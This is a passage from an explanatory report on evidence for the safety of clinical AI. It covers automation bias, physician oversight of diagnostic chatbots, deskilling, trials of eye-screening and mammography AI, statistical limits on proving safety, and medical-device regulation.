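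To separate the two, researchers need to know how clinicians perform without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline. Correct AI support made a correct decision about ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while incorrect support reduced accuracy to significantly below the unaided level.

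Training physicians in AI seems to be a weak defence against its errors. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken a course on AI could choose to consult a language model, and some of them were given recommendations that contained errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, and those exposed to errors scored about 14 points lower. The accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses was 18 points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the effect of errors in that advice, although the newsletter attributes the lower scores to AI exposure in general.

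Showing the reasons behind an AI's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers, according to recent evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians with AI training to test whether a prompt could make them match their scrutiny to the model's accuracy. Making answers easier to check may be more promising, since people appear to defer more when checking is harder. For the lisinopril service, this would mean putting the potassium value, its date and the patient's name beside the proposed renewal, so that checking takes seconds.

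Much of this evidence comes from written cases or still images, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found signs of over-reliance on an AI that listened to consultations and made suggestions in real time.

Drafted messages are a closer test of review before release, because the reviewer starts from a finished text. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary care physicians answered simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

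The doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulated intensive care ward were much better at stopping unsafe recommendations, although they also rejected 29% of the safe ones. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. An extreme dose of a drug that intensive care doctors know well is easier to notice than an outdated fact in a fluent, polite message. A clinic's safety case therefore can't rely on a detection rate from someone else's study.

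Careful review also uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, in which researchers compared AI drafts with real replies. A clinic should expect to see in its own timings that AI mistakes can slow doctors down. If reviewers speed up after the first month, they may have become more efficient or stopped reading, and the clinic can tell which only by planting errors in the drafts.

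### Review before release in g-AMIE

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) measured how reviewers improve an AI's work and how they make it worse, but did not plant errors in it. They built g-AMIE, a restricted version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. It interviews a patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. A second AI agent checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it and can revise the message up to three times.

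After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads these next to the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Nothing in the plan reaches the patient without that approval.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. They performed each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians, who worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, served as overseers without knowing who had conducted each interview. A further 19 graded the results.

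| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Scenarios in which the overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 4 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

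The last row matters most for oversight. The overseers improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They helped more with the human groups' notes, which had more room for improvement. The graders also thought the overseer failed to edit g-AMIE's patient message appropriately in 43% of cases.

The overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up and improved its follow-up plans, but they tended to make its choice of tests worse. In one note, g-AMIE had missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. An average score for diagnostic quality can fail to reflect the value of catching a mistake like that.

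Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations for the disappointing edits. Very good notes can hardly get better, so some of the decline may be regression to the mean. The overseers had no training in the task and couldn't contact the patient themselves. They also edited with billing and future care in mind, which the graders may not have valued. These explanations are plausible, and a trained team with a better screen might do well, but most clinics will also start with untrained reviewers.

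Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study, though comparisons across studies are rough. Overseers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

The comparison between the AI and the human groups deserves less weight than the finding on edits, which comes from comparing the same notes before and after a physician changed them. Text chat suits a chatbot, and physicians don't normally withhold their opinions while taking a history. Vedadi and colleagues, whose study Google's parent company funded, warn against using the results to judge clinicians.

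### A clinic with a physician watching every chat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients rather than actors. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a primary care practice in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients what their diagnosis might be and presented it as something to discuss at the appointment. Their clinician was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand.

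One of seven supervising physicians watched each chat live through a shared screen. They were to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential clinical harm from the conversation. After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but they stepped in with remarks three times. Once they asked about symptoms of a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Once they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and once they corrected AMIE's error of treating a past operation as still to come. At least the first two remarks bear on safety, so counting only the stops understates the supervisors' contribution.

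The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. This result also doesn't show how good they were at noticing danger, because nobody deliberately put any in the chats. A clinic could test this by having actors describe the early signs of a stroke, for example, to a chatbot instructed to miss them.

Three physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the records eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients with complete enough data (90%). The match was among the first three diagnoses in 73 cases and at the top in 55. Graders who didn't know which were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and the clinicians' about equally, and found no significant difference in the safety of their treatment plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical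 and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians had examined the patients and could read their health records.

These figures may be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the standard was the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list first. Accuracy tended to be higher in these 52 cases. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, so the study provides little evidence about the patients for whom a missed warning would be most dangerous.

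Clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. If a safety case had counted reading the summary as a control, that control would have failed in more than a quarter of the surveyed visits. AMIE's confidence rose during conversations whether or not it was right, so showing that confidence to supervisors would not have helped them decide when to worry.

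Live supervision is probably the safest way to introduce such a system, but a physician has to watch every chat from start to finish, in addition to the time spent on the appointment. This makes sense for a trial but can't relieve a shortage of doctors.

### Skill loss

The detection rate can also fall over time, because reviewers who rely on an AI may get worse at the task itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for this at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the AI, some in the three months before it was introduced and some in the three months after.

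The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. If the whole difference is real, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

That is a large effect for three months, and some of it may have other causes. The study was observational and had no comparison centres that never used the AI. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have kept their skills but paid less attention when the AI was off, though the effect on patients would be much the same.

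Skill loss is most dangerous where the AI handles the easy cases alone and hands over the hard ones. Clinicians then see fewer cases, most of them difficult, and must manage without the AI when it fails. A clinic can check for skill loss by repeating, every few months, the part of the test in which clinicians work without the AI. It can also reserve some ordinary cases for clinicians to decide without help, which takes time but keeps them in practice.

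### Should a clinician have to approve?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in the BMJ. The American College of Physicians wants AI limited to a supportive role. The AMA's John Whyte asked Axios whether anybody with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. (What the law requires of a supervising physician is a separate question.)

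Toro-Tobon thinks this approach is flawed because it moves responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors. In his example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and being liable if the AI was right. Reviewers therefore have a reason to go along with the AI whether or not it is correct.

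The law professor Nicholson Price similarly argues that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians to check each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins calls the burden on physicians "almost superhuman". These critics want others to do more of the work of making AI safe, which is compatible with keeping a clinician involved.

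The JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors) argues that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a human correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes the essay's evidence. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better to begin with and lowered it when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The essay attributes the lack of benefit to deskilling and algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine even after learning that it is more accurate.

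In the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half the physicians use a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with the model had access to answers that were usually better than their own, but mostly didn't benefit.

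The essay's case has several weaknesses, some of which its authors concede. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In one comparison they cite, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Some recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for example on cases with unusual features. Two authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

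In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to the essay by urging caution, based on medicine's long experience with quality improvement. He starts from Donabedian's triad, the standard division of healthcare quality into structure, process and outcomes. Most of the essay's evidence is about process, such as whether the diagnosis was right, and a better process doesn't always leave patients healthier.

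The meta-analysis is also a limited guide to safety because it measures average performance, whereas a clinic may keep a reviewer mainly to stop a few catastrophic errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having. To justify keeping one on these grounds, however, we would need evidence that reviewers stop catastrophic errors, and the mammogram and message experiments aren't encouraging.

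A human and an AI together can also do better than either alone if the system chooses well which cases the human sees. This happened in Sun and colleagues' X-ray study, where the two were about equally good and made different mistakes. The essay is about tasks where the AI is clearly better, so both results can be true.

Much of the dispute treats "human in the loop" as one thing, but the evidence is uneven across the four ways of dividing the work:

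| Arrangement | Most relevant evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises, human decides | The mammogram experiment, the language-model trials, the Boston clinic | Effects on patients' health |
| Review before release | The message simulation, g-AMIE | Detection of rare errors in a real queue |
| Review after release | None of these studies directly | Whether reviewers find errors in time to act |
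| AI alone within a zone | The comparisons cited in JAMA; for hand-overs, the colonoscopy study | Safety with real patients and no reviewer |

One of the comparisons cited in JAMA did involve real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care. The result supports giving an AI authority over a narrow, measurable task with frequent feedback, but not letting a chatbot diagnose chest pain.

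Review after release is the biggest gap because Doctronic plans to depend on it. A 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of ten dangerous renewals, but if reviewers notice only 60% of the dangerous renewals they see, the chance of catching any is about 26%. To test this, a clinic would plant errors among the sampled cases and measure how long it takes for someone to phone the patient.

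A clinic should decide before the test what result would count as failure, for example reviewers missing more than one in ten potentially fatal errors. If its reviewers fail, it has better options than telling them to be more careful. It can move the check into fixed code, as it could for a missing potassium result. It can have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the AI's, which loses most of the time the AI saves but gives an independent second opinion. Or it can exclude the cases that reviewers get wrong from the AI's operating boundary. Dropping the review is reasonable only if the AI did better without it, on the dangerous cases as well as on average.

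## Showing the safety claim with patients before release

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice the AI's mistakes, but a safety case also includes claims about patients. For the invented lisinopril service, the top claim is that serious harm is no more common than when the clinic's physicians renew the drug themselves. A clinic can collect evidence for this claim in stages, starting with tests that put no patient at risk.

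### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | How it works | What it can support | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | The AI decides old cases with known answers | Accuracy on many cases, including rare ones | Performance on live data, which are messier |
| Simulated patients | Actors or software play patients | Responses to dangers the team thought of | Whether real patients give the same information |
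| Silent running | The AI decides live cases, but nobody acts on its answers | Performance with the clinic's own patients, equipment and missing data | What staff and patients do with the answers |
| Supervised use | The AI's decisions affect care while a clinician can step in | Whether the joint system works with its supervisor | Safety without the supervisor, and rare harms |
| Randomised trial | Chance determines which patients get the new arrangement | Whether the arrangement does better or worse than the alternative | Rare harms, other clinics and later versions of the AI |

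At every stage, the clinic has to test the AI on the decision it will make in use. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), an AI doctor got the diagnosis right in 91% of 254 synthetic cases but the treatment right in only 54%, so its diagnostic score would be a poor guide to how well it chooses treatments.

In a silent run of the lisinopril service, physicians would handle every renewal request without seeing the AI's answers, while the software logged what the AI would have done. After three months, the clinic would ask a second physician with the full record to judge who was right on each request that the AI would have approved and the first physician refused. The run would also provide data to replace guesses in the hazard analysis, such as the estimate that 4% of potassium results fail to arrive. It couldn't show whether the duty physician would have answered a hand-over, or whether the AI's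 approvals would have hurt anyone, because they never took effect.

Supervised use, as in the Boston clinic's 100 chats with AMIE, has a different limitation. When a supervisor corrects a dangerous decision before it harms the patient, the outcome data don't show the AI's mistake. The clinic therefore has to assess the AI's original decisions as well as patient outcomes.

### The first autonomous eye test

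Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images or results. The trial behind the decision took place in 2017. Its figures describe an early system, but its design is still worth copying.

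*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

The practices' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. If the AI kept rejecting the images, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried again. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded those. The experts therefore had better images than the AI, which made the test harder for the AI to pass.

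The researchers fixed the thresholds in advance, with input from the FDA. The trial would succeed only if it could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%:

| Measure | Level to rule out | Target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The AI passed on both counts. Abràmoff and colleagues also say its sensitivity exceeds 85%. The measured value does, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The AI missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, though it detected all 16 with the most advanced form.

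These figures leave out people without a usable result. Of the 852 people the experts graded, 33 (4%) had images the AI couldn't read, and ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 83%. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the AI had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Any trial with missing results should report a worst case like this.

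In *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025) report that autonomous diagnostic AI must currently have an interval with a lower limit above 80% for both measures. The trial's main result would meet this requirement, but the worst case would not, because its lower limit for sensitivity is 76.7%. They also warn that testing against weaker reference standards, such as the one for a widely used public set of eye images, typically overstates accuracy by 10–30%. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the practices.

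The trial was a silent run, because the practices never saw the AI's answers. It measured the AI's accuracy with ordinary staff and equipment, but not whether patients with a positive result would see an eye doctor.

### What happened in later use

A diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, gave the system a harder test. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on 875 patients, nearly all of whom an eye doctor also examined. Only 63% got a result from the AI. Staff couldn't obtain images from 10.5% of patients, and the AI rejected the images of another 26.1%.

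The procedure probably explains much of the difference from the trial. The hospital used no eye drops, which almost a quarter of the trial's participants had needed, and staff couldn't retake images once they had sent them to the AI. The patients without a result were also older, averaging over 60, compared with 46 for those who got one.

The rejection rate also depended on the person taking the images. The AI rejected 47% of a medical student's image sets on the first day and none by the fourth. After a break of more than six months, it rejected 19%. The hospital would have seen this variation without any change to the software.

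Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, followed a larger group of 1,716 patients at the same hospital. They show how much depends on the rule for unreadable images:

| How to count patients without a result | Share of people with more than mild disease whom the AI finds or refers |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% |
| Count them as missed | 53% |
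| Refer them all to an eye doctor | About 94% |

The last figure comes from their counts of 313 patients with more than mild disease, 18 of whom the AI wrongly cleared. Referral makes the arrangement much safer, but 900 of the 1,716 patients would still need to see an eye doctor. A clinic that bought the AI expecting 4% of images to be unreadable, as in the original trial, would have far too few appointments.

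Adoption has been slow. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. The manufacturer reports deployment in over 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

Developers have kept running new trials after the first one. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another registered study, which the manufacturer ran at eight practices when it paired an improved version with a handheld camera that covers less of the retina. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reported on a competing system that had gone through three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients.

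### MASAI, a trial of the whole arrangement

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a screening procedure rather than an AI by itself. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the alternative in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the software also marked suspicious areas.

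Radiologists made every decision about recalling a woman for more tests, but the AI score determined how many of them read her images. A woman with cancer and a low score therefore had one reader instead of two. In the first 80,000 women, about 7% of the AI group scored 10, and these women had 85% of the cancers that screening found.

Lång and colleagues set a safety limit for an early check on those 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

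The main outcome, whether the AI arrangement led to too many interval cancers, took longer to measure. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. Counting them is a better test than counting the cancers found at screening, because some of those might never have caused harm.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. This design suits an AI whose main benefit is saving work, since a hospital might adopt it even if patients do no better. The researchers chose a margin of 20% after weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. Screening with AI would pass if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its interval-cancer rate to that of standard screening was below 1.20.

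Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, completed the results:

| Result | AI arrangement | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
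| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The arrangement therefore narrowly passed, with 44% fewer readings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The counts were 82 and 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

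The trial was also rather small for its margin. With identical rates in the two groups, the upper limit would have been about 1.34 and the arrangement would have failed. It passed because the AI group did better, which may or may not reflect a real advantage.

One concern is overdiagnosis. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the control group. These cancers haven't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. About half of the extra ones were high-grade, so finding them was probably useful.

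MASAI doesn't support letting the AI clear women without a radiologist, because the trial didn't test this. In the early analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1–7, or about one per 5,000 examinations, but a radiologist had read all of those examinations. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

The study also covered only one country, one type of X-ray machine and one AI, and most of its radiologists were experienced. In the UK, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) found a similar gain in detection with a different workflow, but a workload reduction of at most 31%.

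Software can also change before a trial reports its results. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared the trial's version of the AI with a newer one on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. These results are reassuring, but because they come from past records, the evidence for the new version is weaker than the trial's evidence for the version it tested.

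### Doctronic's 500 consultations

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) reports a benchmark that Doctronic ran before its Utah launch, using 500 consecutive urgent-care consultations from the first week of March 2025. The benchmark was neither a silent run nor a trial. Doctronic's AI interviewed each patient by text and wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. An OpenAI model compared the two notes and classified the top diagnosis as matching in 405 cases (81%) and the treatment plans as compatible in 496 (99.2%).

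The clinicians received the AI's note before they saw the patient. Some of the agreement may therefore be automation bias, and there is no way to tell how much. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this and state that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". They didn't follow up the patients, and they all own shares in Doctronic.

One of their published examples shows how loose a match could be. A woman had a sore throat and an upset stomach. The AI listed a viral infection first and suggested an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep throat. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the patient for it too. The model rated the two plans as matching. In the plan section, the clinician had written little more than a note that they had reviewed the "plan of care from intake" with the patient. That was apparently the AI's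 own plan.

The AI wasn't always at fault when it disagreed with the clinician. A physician reviewed the 97 cases in which the model had marked their top diagnoses as different, and preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9. The physician judged the diagnoses to be the same in another 36, and the remaining 17 were unclear. However, the physician could easily recognise which notes came from the AI. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* goes well beyond the evidence when it presents the study as showing accuracy on a par with experienced physicians.

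These figures show very little about repeat prescriptions. Urgent care involves diagnosing a new complaint. When a prescription is renewed, the patient already has a diagnosis and a drug, and the AI has to check whether anything has made the drug unsafe. An AI could be excellent at recognising sinusitis and still approve a blood-pressure tablet for a patient with dangerously high potassium.

A high agreement rate would be weak evidence of safety even if the 500 cases had been renewals. Suppose 2% of renewal requests are unsafe. An AI that approved every request would agree with a perfect clinician 98% of the time, yet it would approve all 20 unsafe requests in every 1,000.

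A more useful benchmark would include a few hundred past requests that physicians had good reason to refuse, mixed with ordinary ones. The AI would get only the information it has in Utah: the label, the pharmacy history and the patient's answers. The result would be the share of unsafe requests it approved. A silent run could then check whether the AI does as well with live requests.

### The rule of three

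Suppose a service makes *n* decisions and none of them harms a patient. The true risk could still be well above zero, because harm may be too rare to have shown up yet. If each decision has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

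(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Cases without harm | Upper 95% limit | Harmful cases this would allow per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Even if all of Doctronic's first 250 renewals were harmless, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 83. That would be alarming for a service that expects many thousands of patients.

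The formula assumes that every harmful case is detected. If follow-up detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. With full detection, a single harmful case raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.9% for 250 cases. The limit also applies only to future patients who resemble those in the test, and only to the same version of the AI.

The *n* for sensitivity is the number of cases the AI should catch, which is easy to confuse with the total number of cases. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, an AI screened 1,051 patients and missed no one who needed a referral. But only 25 patients needed one, so the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity is 86.3%. Similarly, 1,000 renewals without harm are weak evidence of how the AI handles unsafe requests if only five of the requests were unsafe.

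Comparing two groups takes far more cases. Suppose physicians' own lisinopril renewals cause serious harm once in 1,000. A trial would need nearly a million renewals to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally safe AI service causes serious harm at most 20% more often. A clinic can't run that trial, so it has to measure something more common, such as approvals that an expert with the full record judges dangerous.

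### Choosing the comparator

Whether an AI looks safe enough depends on the care its patients would otherwise get. The eye-screening AI had a sensitivity of 87% when measured against ideal care (expert readers with the best images), so it missed 13% of people with the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies of usual care in which eye doctors' sensitivity was 33%, 34% and 73%. Hunt and colleagues give a range of only 30–40%, which makes the AI's advantage look larger than it does against the 73% figure.

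Many patients get no examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites a finding that 50–60% of people with diabetes on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, had yearly eye examinations. If only half of 100 people with retinopathy are examined, even a doctor who detects every case among them finds 50, while an AI that examines all 100 and detects 87% of cases finds 87.

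The randomised trial ACCESS tested this advantage in young people with diabetes. According to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, everyone offered the AI at a diabetes appointment completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those who got a conventional referral. Only 64% of those with abnormal results went on to see an eye-care provider.

For prescription renewals, ideal care is a physician with the full record and recent tests. Usual care may be a covering doctor who clears a queue of requests in a few minutes, and with no care, the patient runs out of tablets. A company has an incentive to compare its service with no care, because almost any service looks good beside it. That comparison is fair only for patients who would otherwise have gone without care. During a silent run, the clinic could ask patients what they would do if the service didn't exist,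 and report results separately for those who would have seen their own doctor.

The comparator also limits where a result applies. MASAI saved work because the usual arrangement had two readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in a programme with one reader per mammogram. MASAI's rules would add work there, since every examination would still need one reader and those with a score of 10 would need a second.

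The comparator can also get worse over time. If a hospital allows each new version of an AI to have a rate of harm up to 20% higher than the version before, four updates could double the rate, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. To prevent this, the safety case should specify the original form of care as the comparator for every later version, and the margin should be set before anyone sees the results.

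## Getting permission and deciding who is answerable

A clinic can break the law by using an AI even if it has good evidence that the AI is safe. Medical-device law governs which products a company may sell for a medical purpose, and the law on medical practice governs who may diagnose and prescribe. IDx-DR, an AI that screens for diabetic eye disease, mainly had to satisfy device law, because it reports a result and a human treats the patient. An AI that renews prescriptions has to satisfy both laws, and permission under one doesn't satisfy the other.

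### Authorisation as a medical device

The evidence a maker needs depends on the country, the risk and, in the US, whether a similar device is already on sale:

| Where | Route | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| US | 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market |
| US | De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk is safe and effective under stated controls |
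| US | Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials |
| EU | CE marking | The device meets the Medical Device Regulation, with a clinical evaluation; an outside body checks all but the lowest-risk software |
| Great Britain | UKCA marking, or in many cases a CE mark | Similar evidence, under rules based on older EU law |

IDx-DR went through the FDA's De Novo route, with clinical evidence from its 900-patient trial. In the EU, software goes into the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The AI Act will add duties on data, record-keeping and human oversight, but these don't apply to medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest.

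A medical device mark doesn't authorize software to prescribe. The UK's Human Medicines Regulations reserve prescribing for listed professions, and EU law defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional. A company could therefore sell an AI for handling lisinopril renewals as a device in London or Paris, but a human would still have to issue the prescriptions.

### The FDA's position on generative AI

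The device routes suit narrow tools, which a maker can test on a fixed set of cases. A chatbot can receive any question in any wording. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency is considering a "competency-based approach" similar to the way doctors are assessed, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how it would work:

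1. The maker places each function on a grid. One axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the harm from a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics alone for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment alone for a stroke.
2. The maker tests the finished product, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten abilities. These include recognising emergencies, staying within scope, deferring when uncertain and calculating doses. Sending every patient to the emergency department counts as a failure.
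3. The maker confirms the results with clinical evidence, which could come from past records, silent running, actors, clinicians' review of real cases or a prospective study. Only some devices would need a prospective study.
4. Monitoring continues after release. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for better monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this exchange. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of the software and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. This is true, but monitoring finds harm only after it has happened. The exchange is reasonable for acne cream and much less reasonable for apixaban, where the first sign of a bad renewal could be a brain haemorrhage.

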